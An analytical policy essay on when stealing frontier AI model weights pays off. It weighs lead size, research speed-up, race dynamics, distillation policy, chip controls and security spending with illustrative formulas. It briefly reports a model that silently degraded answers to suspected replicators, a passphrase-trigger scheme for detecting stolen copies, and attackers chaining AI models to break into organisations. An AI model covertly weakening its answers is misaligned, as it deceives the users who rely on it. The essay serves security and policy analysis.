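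The value of theft also depends on why the lead is wide. If the leader pulls ahead while a rival keeps the same chips and staff, the rival can use the new model about as well as the old one, unless the new one needs much more computing power or has a very unfamiliar design. The rival's gain from theft should therefore keep rising for a long time as the lead grows. But a rival that is far behind because it has few chips and little expertise can make only limited use of any frontier model. The falling side of the hump mostly describes rivals like this, and so, probably, do the East German figures, which largely compare stronger industries with weaker ones. A country with no AI industry could be the furthest behind and still gain little from stealing a model, unless it needed only a few copies or could pass the weights to an ally with more chips.

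## When a small lead still makes theft valuable

A rival only a few months behind can still gain a lot from stealing a model. Some thieves mainly want one particular ability, and some could turn a few months' use into an advantage that lasts for years. Published estimates of the lag also leave out models that developers haven't released, so the real lead may be larger.

### One dangerous ability may be enough

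A thief planning the kind of terrible act that Nevo fears needs a model that is good enough for the task. Stealing one remains valuable until the thief can get a substitute that is also good enough.

For a given lead, the time a thief saves by stealing a model depends on the score at which the dangerous ability appears. Suppose the stolen model scores 160 on the ECI, the best open-weight model is 8 points behind at 152, and open models gain 15 points a year. If the ability appears at 153, an open model will have it in less than a month, so theft saves little time. If it appears at 159, the thief would otherwise wait 5.6 months.

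Anthropic tests its models against thresholds of this kind. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, it treats the model as having CB-1 abilities, which relate to making known chemical and biological weapons. It does not treat the model as having CB-2 abilities, which relate to novel weapons, partly because the model's weaknesses limit how well it can stand in for scarce experts. Someone who wanted a novel weapon would therefore gain little from stealing Opus 5.5, even though it was one of the best models when it came out.

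A nearly equal model can also be useless as a substitute if a task requires a level of capability it doesn't reach. Kimi K3 was only about five months behind on the ECI, but it never managed the most serious kind of attack in the government tests, so a thief who wanted to break into computers through Chrome in July 2026 could not have relied on it.

Nevo is concerned about the harm a stolen model could do, which can be enormous even when the thief gains only a few months over waiting for an open model with the same ability. The best objection is that theft only brings the attack forward, because if open models are half a year behind, a patient terrorist group will be able to download the ability in half a year.

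How much a thief loses by waiting depends on what defenders do in the meantime. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes the months between a model's development and its release as a chance for society to prepare. Security firms could use the new model to find and fix software flaws before attackers can exploit them with public models. An attack that would work today might then fail in six months, so a thief would have good reason to steal the model now.

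Lohn doubts that defenders can move so quickly. AI can help write patches, but some systems are hard to shut down or restart, and patches occasionally crash the computers they are meant to protect. Attackers can also study a published patch to learn what it fixes, then attack whoever hasn't installed it. If defences barely improve in six months, the world is in more danger, but the thief has less reason to hurry.

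An open substitute for a stolen model may also arrive later than the general lag suggests, because its developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data or decide not to publish the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that thieves don't face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that make companies careful. If the makers of open models become more careful about one dangerous ability, theft could remain the easiest way to get it for much longer than half a year.

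### Models that outsiders can't use

A rival can buy access to a released model, test it and train on its answers, but it can do none of this with a model that the developer keeps to itself. Lohn told the US government commission in April 2026 that China had only limited reasons to steal AI until recently, and gave Claude Mythos as one example of why this was changing. Outsiders could not try the model, so China would have to steal it to find out what it could do.

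Anthropic had launched Mythos Preview that month for selected technology companies and critical infrastructure operators to find and fix flaws in their software. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the US government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, and that Anthropic suspended access to both. The government had lifted the controls by the end of the month, but access to Mythos 5 was restored only for a limited group of approved American organisations.

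According to the Russian news report *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), Amodei said he planned to release Mythos in February 2026 but held back wider access for four months to strengthen its safeguards. He did not consider distillation a serious commercial threat and was more worried that another model might pick up the dangerous abilities without the safeguards. Restricting access makes distillation harder, but it also makes the weights more valuable to a thief, because distillation is one substitute for stealing them.

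Someone who steals a model's weights may get more than a paying customer does. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (*System Card*, 2026). Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Ferren, in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself*, reports that the earlier Fable 5 silently limited its answers to users suspected of trying to replicate Anthropic's technology. Anthropic apologised in June after this came out. A rival that distilled Fable 5 without knowing about the limits might have trained on deliberately weakened answers.

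*Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, by the American think tank IAPS, calls unreleased models a prime target for theft. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found three unreleased models, which had finished training at various times between July and October.

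If the public frontier moves at 15 points a year, an internal model three months ahead of it adds 3.75 points to a rival's gap. A rival 8 points behind the best public model would be 11.75 points behind the internal one. At the same catch-up speed, this three-month lead more than doubles the value of earlier use, from 2.1v to 4.6v. AI Frontiers similarly says that a fast follower could reach the leading edge only by stealing a model before its release.

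Christopher Covino and Oscar Delaney argue in The Cipher Brief that internal models will become attractive targets as China closes the gap. When public models are nearly equal, most of what remains worth stealing is inside the companies, so a thief would look there. This is compatible with the claim that a narrow gap discourages theft, because internal models become more attractive relative to public ones without necessarily being worth more than before.

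Covino and Delaney also describe how theft could be combined with distillation. A country short of chips could steal a large internal model, use it to train smaller and cheaper ones, and run those instead. This would partly offset the chip shortage, and Chinese companies could sell the smaller models at low prices.

Lohn himself gives the best reason to doubt that China badly wants secret American models. He thinks American companies are racing to build the most capable AI at any cost, while China is trying to get its AI used as widely as possible. Chinese companies give away models that are good enough for many purposes, and a secret model a few months ahead would not help much to spread their use. Selling access to a stolen model would also be difficult. Banerjee expects the victim to release its own best model and undercut the thief. He adds that a developer could train a model to react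 to a secret passphrase, then use the phrase to check whether somebody else's product was a stolen copy.

These objections matter less to an intelligence service, which would use the model in secret. It might not even need the weights. Lohn says that AI companies also hold a backlog of thousands of newly discovered software flaws, which a thief could take instead. That list would lose value as companies fixed the flaws, while the model could keep finding new ones. Lohn nevertheless described the danger that AI would greatly strengthen China's hacking as "more hypothetical than realized" so far.

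### Models that speed up research

Banerjee thinks an unreleased model is worth stealing mainly if it can do AI research. His example is an imaginary GPT-8 that makes research five times as fast. He thinks a country that was behind could leap ahead much more easily if it stole this model and used it to develop its own models.

Suppose a rival needs L months to match the leader's model without theft, and the stolen model makes its research m times as fast. In those L months the thief makes mL months of progress at its old pace, when it would otherwise have made L. The extra progress is

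**(m − 1)L months**

The table gives the results for a rival four months from catching up. The last column is based on the assumption that the rival's old pace was 15 points a year.

| Speed-up (m) | Progress in four months | Extra progress | In index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 4.8 months | 0.8 months | 1 |
| 2 | 8 months | 4 months | 5 |
| 5 | 20 months | 16 months | 20 |

The result depends far more on the speed-up than on the lead. With a fivefold speed-up, a rival one month behind would gain four months of progress, as much as a rival four months behind would gain with a twofold speed-up.

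Banerjee's fivefold speed-up is an illustration, and the real figure is probably much lower. In the Opus 5.5 system card of September 2026, Anthropic said its measurements did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its development. According to the Indian Express, however, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR used Anthropic's own version of the ECI and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

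Internal models made much of the difference to how fast progress appeared to be. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and that its rate did not otherwise change.

Anthropic then changed its assessment. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company said in a filing on 10 November that it had met its safety policy's threshold for a doubling of progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The September finding therefore no longer describes where Anthropic thinks it is heading, though nobody has shown that any released model doubles the pace of research.

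The date of the doubling is also uncertain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that models from July had crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not been crossed by then.

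If AI caused between half and all of the 0.9 increase that METR found, m is between 1.45 and 1.9. A thief four months behind would then gain 1.8 to 3.6 months of extra progress, if the stolen model helped it as much as it helps Anthropic.

It probably wouldn't, because the thief would have fewer chips. The Indian Express says that Anthropic employees using the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, on average. This comes from informal polls and interviews, so it may be too high. But even a true twelvefold gain in people's work need not make research 12 times as fast, because researchers also have to wait for experiments to run. If waiting takes up a share w of the time and the model makes everything else k times as fast, then

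**m = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)**

If k is 12 and researchers spend half their time waiting, m is 1.85. For a rival with so few chips that its researchers spend three-quarters of their time waiting, m is 1.3, and four months with the stolen model would give it 1.2 months of extra progress. Both waiting shares are invented. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks at Anthropic, but Anthropic has far more computing power than the Chinese developers.

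A thief might also not know how to use the model well. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained that revealing what was driving the acceleration could give others a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). If he is right, some of the speed-up may come from methods that a thief would not find in the weights.

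The thief's own models already speed up its research. If they make research 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the stolen model would make it twice as fast, then m is 2 divided by 1.5, or about 1.33. Over four months, the thief gains about 1.3 months, while a rival with no useful research model would gain four.

The leap ahead that Banerjee describes is even harder, because the leader has the same model. If the model makes both companies' research five times as fast, the thief makes 20 months of progress in four months, but so does a leader that started at the same pace. The thief would avoid falling further behind, which could be worth a great deal, but it would overtake the leader only if it had some other advantage. AI Frontiers argues that China could use a stolen research model to shift the balance of power because it has a better energy supply and is willing to build on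 a large scale.

### How much a lasting gain is worth

Earlier use is worth less every day, because the thief's own models would have kept improving. Extra research progress can last much longer. If the thief stays G points above the path it would otherwise have followed for H years, the gain is

**value of a lasting gain = vGH**

A rival that stays 8 points above its former path for three years gains 24v. Temporary use of a model 8 points ahead is worth only 2.1v if the rival catches up at 15 points a year. The lasting gain is therefore worth about 11 times as much. It would match the value of temporary use after only 3.2 months.

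A small lead also reduces the value of theft less when the thief's gain lasts. Halving the gap from 8 points to 4 cuts the value of temporary use by three-quarters, to about 0.5v, but cuts the value of a three-year gain by only half, to 12v.

To keep the full 8 points, the thief would have to go on improving as fast as before from its new starting point. It could do this by doubling the speed of its research while the stolen model is still better than its own. At its normal speed of s points a year, a rival covers the gap G in the catch-up time, so multiplying its speed by m over that time adds (m − 1)G points. This is the full 8 points if m is 2, and 2.4 points if m is 1.3, as for the rival that was short of chips. Even 2.4 points would be worth 7.2v if the gain lasted three years, more than three times the value of temporary use.

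The strongest doubt is whether a thief at the frontier could keep up its old speed. Part of a follower's speed comes from copying what others have shown to work, and a thief that has caught up with the leader has less to copy. If its speed fell from 15 points a year to 10 after the theft, its 8-point advantage over where it would have been without the theft would shrink by 5 points a year and disappear after 1.6 years. The gain would then be worth 6.4v instead of 24v.

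If the thief also cut back its own research, as East German industry did, it could eventually be less advanced than it would have been without the theft.

Covino and Delaney think stolen models that automate research or produce training data could help Chinese developers build the next generation of models and reach long-term parity with the United States. This is most plausible if the thief also takes the developer's methods. In a separate study of algorithmic insights (the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems), RAND says that stealing them could save an adversary years of work.

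Banerjee describes one way the weights could reveal such methods. If OpenAI trained a model on its internal documents, a thief might be able to extract trade secrets by asking it questions. A reader of his post doubts that developers train current frontier models on such information. But AI Frontiers reports that Google has an internal coding assistant trained on proprietary data, and stealing a model like that could help a rival catch up more than stealing a better one made for the public.

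### When being first is the prize

We have assumed so far that a thief values a better model for what it can do. In a race, its value depends on whether it is the best. A rival in second place might value a small improvement enormously if it put the rival in first, and care little about a large improvement that left it second.

Lohn thinks American companies hope to build AI that can improve itself, and that they believe the first to succeed would gain a lead that others could not close. Zvi thinks a simple extrapolation from METR's findings puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away, though he accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could slow progress. If only one company can win such a race, a company could lose it by being a month behind.

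It may seem to follow that a rival just behind the leader has the most to gain from theft. That is true only if the theft moves the rival forward by a limited amount. Suppose the chance that a rival d points behind eventually wins the race is

**p = 1 / (1 + e^(d/4))**

so that two equal companies have an even chance each. The table compares a theft that gives a lasting boost of 5 points, the result of a twofold speed-up over four months, with one that closes the whole gap permanently. The formula and the boost are for illustration only.

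| Points behind | Chance of winning without theft | Chance with a 5-point boost | Gain from the boost | Gain from closing the whole gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 62% | 30 percentage points | 18 percentage points |
| 8 | 12% | 32% | 20 percentage points | 38 percentage points |
| 16 | 2% | 6% | 4 percentage points | 48 percentage points |
| 24 | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1 percentage point | 50 percentage points |

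A 5-point boost helps the nearest rival most, because it can change who wins. It makes almost no difference to a rival 24 points behind. If theft closes the whole gap for good, every rival ends up with an even chance, so the one furthest behind gains most.

The disagreement over whether a narrow gap discourages theft stems from different assumptions about whether the thief wants a better model or the best one. A thief that just wants a better model has little to gain when the gap is narrow, but a narrow gap can make theft more attractive to one that wants the best model, provided that theft helps it without making the two companies equal. Theft seems unlikely to make them equal if the thief lacks the leader's chips and know-how.

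Glitz and Meyersson found that spying brought larger gains to East Germany's more advanced industries. This doesn't support the close-race argument, because those industries weren't competing for a single prize. They were able to use what the spies sent, which is a separate reason for a near rival to steal.

Copying the weights only gives a thief the same model as the leader, so the close-race argument also depends on the thief having a way to pass the leader. It could do so by combining the stolen model with its own strengths, or because the leader slows down. Amodei has called for a voluntary slowdown, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported, according to The Indian Express. A thief that kept developing its models while the leader held back could take first place even if its research was slower.

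Recent models have not stayed first for long, and companies that lost the lead have often regained it. A thief that took the lead would probably lose it within a few months, unless AI starts to speed up AI research so much that rivals can't catch the leader.

If Lohn is right that China is competing for users and American companies to be first, the close-race argument fits American developers best. The top few American developers are often only weeks apart, but a few weeks could matter a lot if one of them were about to build an AI that could improve itself.

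## From the payoff to the decision to steal, and the security it calls for

A rival can have a lot to gain from a developer's weights and still decide not to steal them, because it also has to consider its chance of success, the cost of the operation and the penalty if the victim finds out who did it.

### When a theft is worth attempting

If V is the payoff, p is the chance of success, C is the cost of the operation, q is the chance that the victim identifies the thief and F is the penalty that would follow, then

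**expected gain = pV − C − qF**

Suppose an operation costs $100 million, has a 10% chance of success and carries no penalty. The thief breaks even on average if the weights are worth $1 billion to it. If they are worth $2 billion, it can expect $200 million, which justifies the cost. If they are worth $0.8 billion, it can expect only $80 million and would do better not to try.

The formula for earlier use connects these amounts to the size of the lead. The table assumes that the rival gains 15 points a year and that having a model one point better is worth $375 million a year to it. All the amounts are invented.

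| Gap | Payoff from theft | Expected gain at a 10% chance of success | Chance of success at which theft breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | $0.8bn | −$20m | 12.5% |
| 8.9 points | $1.0bn | $0 | 10% |
| 12.6 points | $2.0bn | $100m | 5% |
| 16 points | $3.2bn | $220m | 3.1% |

The payoff from stealing rises smoothly with the gap, but a thief decides to steal only once the gap reaches about nine points. A small increase in the lead therefore changes the decision only if the gap was already just below that threshold.

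Penalties can also change the decision. If the victim had a 40% chance of identifying the thief and the penalty were $250 million, the $2 billion theft would only break even. Such a penalty may be hard to impose on a state, though. Many intrusions stay secret for years, and Just Security, discussing distillation, points out that the United States would struggle to enforce indictments against people in China.

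The cost is also hard to estimate. A government that already employs skilled hackers might spend far less than $100 million on one more target, and if it fails to get the weights, it could still steal code or research notes.

AI is probably also making attacks easier. Lohn describes a Chinese attacker who linked about twenty AI models, each with its own job, to attack real organisations. The techniques were old, but the models could try many of them, which weakens defences that depend on several imperfect layers. Theft could become worthwhile for this reason alone, even if the developer's lead stays the same.

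### What is known about motives

Lohn testified that China's incentives to steal American AI were "mixed", though stronger than they used to be. China cares more about wide use of AI than about having the best model, and it distrusts foreign systems. Its internet controls keep out American AI services, and Lohn thinks its government may fear depending on technology that the United States could cut off in a crisis.

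The fear of being cut off is a reason to avoid American products but hardly a reason to avoid theft, since nobody can cut off a stolen copy. The worry about hidden triggers does apply to stolen weights. Still, a government can be reluctant to rely on American AI and want to learn from it. Lohn also says that China is certainly taking active steps to acquire the technology by recruiting researchers, smuggling chips and copying models' outputs.

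*Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (February 2026) says Google had not seen direct attacks on frontier models by advanced persistent threat groups (well-resourced, often state-backed hackers who stay inside a network for a long time). Google had, however, seen frequent attempts by private companies to extract models' abilities through their outputs.

A second Google report, out by September, found that both state-backed spies and extortion gangs had increasingly targeted private AI research and models between April and June (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, 2026). One Chinese state group targeted AI research at academic, medical and military institutions in North America. Gangs stole models, prompts and source code from companies in several industries and threatened to publish them unless the victims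 paid. In one case, SecurityBrief US reports, attackers took drug research and a private AI model from a healthcare organisation and demanded a ransom.

CNN quotes Google as including model weights among the "high-value targets for espionage, extortion, and resource theft". But the cases above mostly involve hospitals, universities and ordinary companies, whose models are far from the frontier. These cases show that thieves think AI models are worth stealing, but provide little evidence of how hard anyone is trying to steal a frontier model.

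They also can't show that a wider American lead caused more attempts. The gap between open and closed models was roughly steady in the first half of 2026, so the extra attacks didn't follow any clear widening. Meanwhile, more organisations had started using AI, which gave thieves more to steal, and Anthropic had launched a model with new hacking abilities that most outsiders couldn't use. Google may also have become better at spotting this kind of attack, and extortion gangs may not care who leads.

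A proper test would need a record of theft attempts against each leading developer, including the attempts that failed. Researchers could then compare the number of attempts in the weeks after a developer pulled ahead with the number in the weeks after its rivals caught up. The comparison would still be hard to interpret, because a developer that expects more attacks may tighten its security at the same time. The data that Khanna requested from five companies would be a start, if they provide it and he publishes it.

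### How other policies change the payoff

A policy that protects the leader's advantage can make theft more attractive. At $375 million for each point-year, the weights are worth $600 million to a rival that is 8 points behind and gains 20 points a year with the help of distillation. If the leader blocks distillation and the rival slows to 15 points a year, the weights are worth $800 million. If the gap then widens to 12 points, the payoff reaches $1.8 billion, and the $100 million operation with a 10% chance of success is worth attempting.

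The leader is still better off blocking distillation if it protects its weights well enough, because the rival gets the benefit of distillation for certain but in this example would fail to steal the weights nine times out of ten. However, the security the leader had before may no longer be enough.

Restricting a model's release has a similar effect, because it also blocks distillation. Publishing the weights lowers the payoff from stealing them, but only by giving them to everyone.

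Chip controls make a stolen model more valuable by slowing a rival's own progress, but they also limit how much the rival can use it. Moonshot's expected delays illustrate the tradeoff. Suppose Moonshot has just released a model 8 points behind the leader's and will match the leader's present model with its next release. If that release were six months away, having the leader's model in the meantime would be worth $1.5 billion at the same invented value. If the loss of overseas computing power lengthened the wait to a year, the figure would double to $3 billion. The controls would then make theft less valuable than before only if they cut what Moonshot got out of the stolen model by more than half.

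They might do that to a company that wanted to serve the public, but probably not to a spy agency. The November rule increases scrutiny of chip sales to third-party data centres and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The licence requirement for data centres applies when one centre, or several linked ones, would give companies from China and other listed countries more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026).

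An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a two-terabyte model needs at least 25 H100s. A thief that stayed just under the limit could run up to 30 copies, each able to handle many requests at once, and an intelligence service could do a lot with that many. The rule also doesn't remove the chips already in China.

Some Chinese developers are more exposed than others. VOA quotes consultant Paul Triolo as saying that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres, while others train on a mix of Nvidia and Chinese chips. Reuters' *US-Embargo wirft China bei KI-Entwicklung offenbar zurück* reports that Moonshot is looking for alternatives in Europe. Some operators that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, so the full effect on rivals' speed won't be clear for some time.

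Congress may tighten the controls further. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence package, which Congress had not yet passed.

### American measures against distillation

The United States has warned and threatened Chinese companies over distillation, but as of early December 2026 it had done little that applied to distillation itself. Khaleej Times says distillation is not illegal, but Lohn says it is unclear whether American laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage cover covert distillation.

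Two bills would address this. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which reached the Senate in April, might help make covert distillation explicitly unlawful, though Lohn doubts that it has "the teeth to fully live up to its title". *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to pass it in mid-November. The AI Cyber Defense Act, introduced on 22 October, is milder. It would have NIST, a federal standards agency, work with industry on voluntary standards for detecting and preventing distillation attacks, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

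Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers and seem eager to investigate technology companies, but what they will do about AI is still unclear.

The government could act without a new law. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List could both be used to punish covert distillation that amounted to theft. American firms need a licence to supply companies on the Entity List, and the government usually refuses to grant one. But The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026) reported that the administration had held off listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, although an interagency committee had approved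 the listings in 2025. Reuters reported in late November that Washington had put more companies on a sanctions list after a spying scandal at Nvidia.

Putting a company on the Entity List doesn't necessarily stop it from distilling. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu AI in January 2025, and Anthropic still named it among the companies whose distillation it detected in 2026. Listed Chinese companies have also set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. Just Security therefore proposes following the listing with an executive order that could cut off cloud computing and punish the individuals and proxy services involved. If the companies carried on, full financial sanctions would come next. Just Security accepts that China might retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

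Just Security argues that distillers face a high expected benefit and almost no expected penalty, so qF in the formula is close to zero. Raising the penalty should discourage them. But if the United States imposed its harshest sanctions for distillation, a company would have little left to lose by stealing weights. If penalties are meant to deter theft too, they need to be lighter for distillation than for theft.

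Diplomacy has achieved little so far, and the July meeting with Chinese officials brought no concrete commitments. Khaleej Times reports that Chinese developers have since asked their regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins, so they seem to be taking the threat of punishment seriously. The targeted developers' own safeguards have probably done more to slow distillation than anything the government has done.

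### Raising security before the lead widens

A developer that expects its next model to be much better should improve its security before it finishes training that model. In the first table, widening the gap from 8 to 16 points cuts the break-even chance of success from 12.5% to 3.1%. If the developer's security was just enough to deter this thief before the jump, it would have to make success a quarter as likely or the operation four times as expensive to keep deterring them.

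Waiting until release to improve security would be too late, because the new weights exist as soon as training ends, which can be months earlier. An intruder already inside the network might only have to wait for the file to appear. Improving security after the theft would protect only later models.

The developer usually knows about the jump before its rivals do, which gives it some time to prepare. A thief that learns of the jump only when the developer announces it will start planning later. But the developer shouldn't count on this head start, because employees talk, and an intruder may be able to read internal test results.

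The weights can still be at risk when one rival has little to gain from stealing them, because another thief may have far more to gain. The developer has to consider every plausible thief, and multiply the chance that each one tries and succeeds by the harm it could do with the weights.

The worst harm from a theft may come from someone other than the thief. A terrorist group is unlikely to break into a frontier developer by itself, but it could buy the weights from a more skilled hacker, or download them if an extortion gang carried out a threat to publish them. Even if it only wants money, such a gang may do more damage than a rival that keeps the model to itself.

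A developer can reasonably argue that it doesn't need to protect an ability that is already in an open-weight model anyone can download, because theft would add little to the danger. But if only a rival company has the ability, and controls access to it, terrorists still can't get it, and a theft would put it within their reach.

The developer would have to test even open models on the dangerous task itself, since Kimi K3 failed at browser attacks despite good overall scores. Stealing the weights would also give the thief everything else the model can do. An open model that has caught up in one field can therefore justify dropping the extra protection for that field, but the weights still need enough protection for the most dangerous ability that outsiders lack.

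### How much protection to buy

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) studies how much a defender should spend when the attacker adjusts to its defences. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other responds. Here, the defender decides how much to spend on finding flaws in an AI system and on repairing them after a break-in. The attacker sees this and decides how much effort to put into finding a flaw before the defender does.

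The defender finds flaws at rate D and repairs them at rate R after a break-in. The attacker pays c for each unit of effort, which finds flaws at rate e, and gains B for each unit of time that a break-in lasts. Since a break-in lasts 1/R on average, it is worth B/R. The first small amount of effort improves the attacker's chance of getting in by e/D per unit, so it isn't worth making if Be/(DR) is no more than c. The attacker therefore gives up when

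**D × R ≥ Be/c**

The defender can reach this point by finding flaws faster, repairing them faster, or both. The table applies Majumdar and Chavan's formulas to one of their examples, in which both rates start at 1 and raising the repair rate costs twice as much as raising the discovery rate. The units are arbitrary.

| Cost of attacking (c) | Best discovery rate | Best repair rate | Extra spending | Chance of a break-in |
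|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 73% |
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 58% |
| 0.6 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 0% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0% |

When attacks are very cheap, stopping them would cost the defender too much, so it accepts frequent break-ins and spends money on ending them quickly. Once an attack costs 0.6, it becomes worth spending enough to stop attacks altogether. As attacks get more expensive, stopping them takes less spending, until the defender's existing protection is enough.

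The model covers flaws in AI systems already in use, such as prompts that get past safeguards, where a repair ends the attacker's benefit. A developer can't repair stolen weights, so the thief keeps benefiting until the other AI systems it could use are as good. The advice to spend on fast repair when attacks are cheap therefore doesn't apply to weight theft. The closest equivalent is catching an intruder before the file leaves the network. Once the file is out, the developer can't limit the loss, so prevention matters much more than it does in the model.

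Majumdar and Chavan also leave out rivals' substitutes, penalties and the possibility of several attackers with different aims. They assume that the attacker can see how good the defences are, which a real thief often can't. They chose their numbers for illustration, so a developer can't use the table to work out how much to spend.

One of their results is still useful for weights. If the repair rate is fixed and the defender loses L for each unit of time that a break-in lasts, stopping attacks completely is worthwhile only if raising the discovery rate by one unit costs no more than Lc/(2Be). A larger loss raises this limit, while a larger benefit to the attacker, B, lowers it because deterrence then requires a higher discovery rate. A wider lead probably increases both L and B.

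But L covers only the defender's own loss. If somebody used a stolen model to build a weapon, most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. A developer that counted only its own losses could tolerate a risk of theft that the public would want it to spend more to reduce.

This is a good argument for rules. Lohn recommends mandatory security standards for the largest AI companies, which can afford them, and says Congress should demand assurances that developers can protect their technology before giving them public support. He considers existing laws in California and New York too vague.

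A Senate bill would give the federal government more information about its own AI suppliers. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), it would require large AI contractors to tell the Pentagon how they prevent the theft of model weights, and to report acute national security risks within 72 hours. The bill was still a proposal in October. Its reporting rules could also produce some of the missing data on attempted thefts, though the public might never see it.

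### Security and the race to be first

Better security also makes it more valuable to be first. Suppose the winner of an AI race would earn $100 billion if its weights stayed secret and $40 billion if a rival stole them. With a 50% chance of theft, the winner can expect $70 billion. If better security cuts the chance to 10%, the winner can expect $94 billion, about a third more. Companies and governments might then spend more to win, or take more risks with safety.

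It is uncertain how strongly investors would react if the risk of theft were removed. They have put enormous sums into frontier AI even though a capable state could probably steal the weights. They may expect developers to earn back the money before a thief can compete, or doubt that a thief would have enough chips to take the developers' customers. If so, removing the risk wouldn't speed up their investment much, because it isn't holding them back much now.

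Security can also make it easier for a leading developer to slow down. A developer that pauses to work on safety gives up part of its lead, and if a rival could steal its latest model at any time, the developer might not have much of a lead to give up. George Whitesides, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, says that every month of keeping rivals from stealing American progress "is a month we gain to build the safeguards". That is true only if developers use the month for safeguards. If they build a better model instead, their lead grows and the next theft is worth more.
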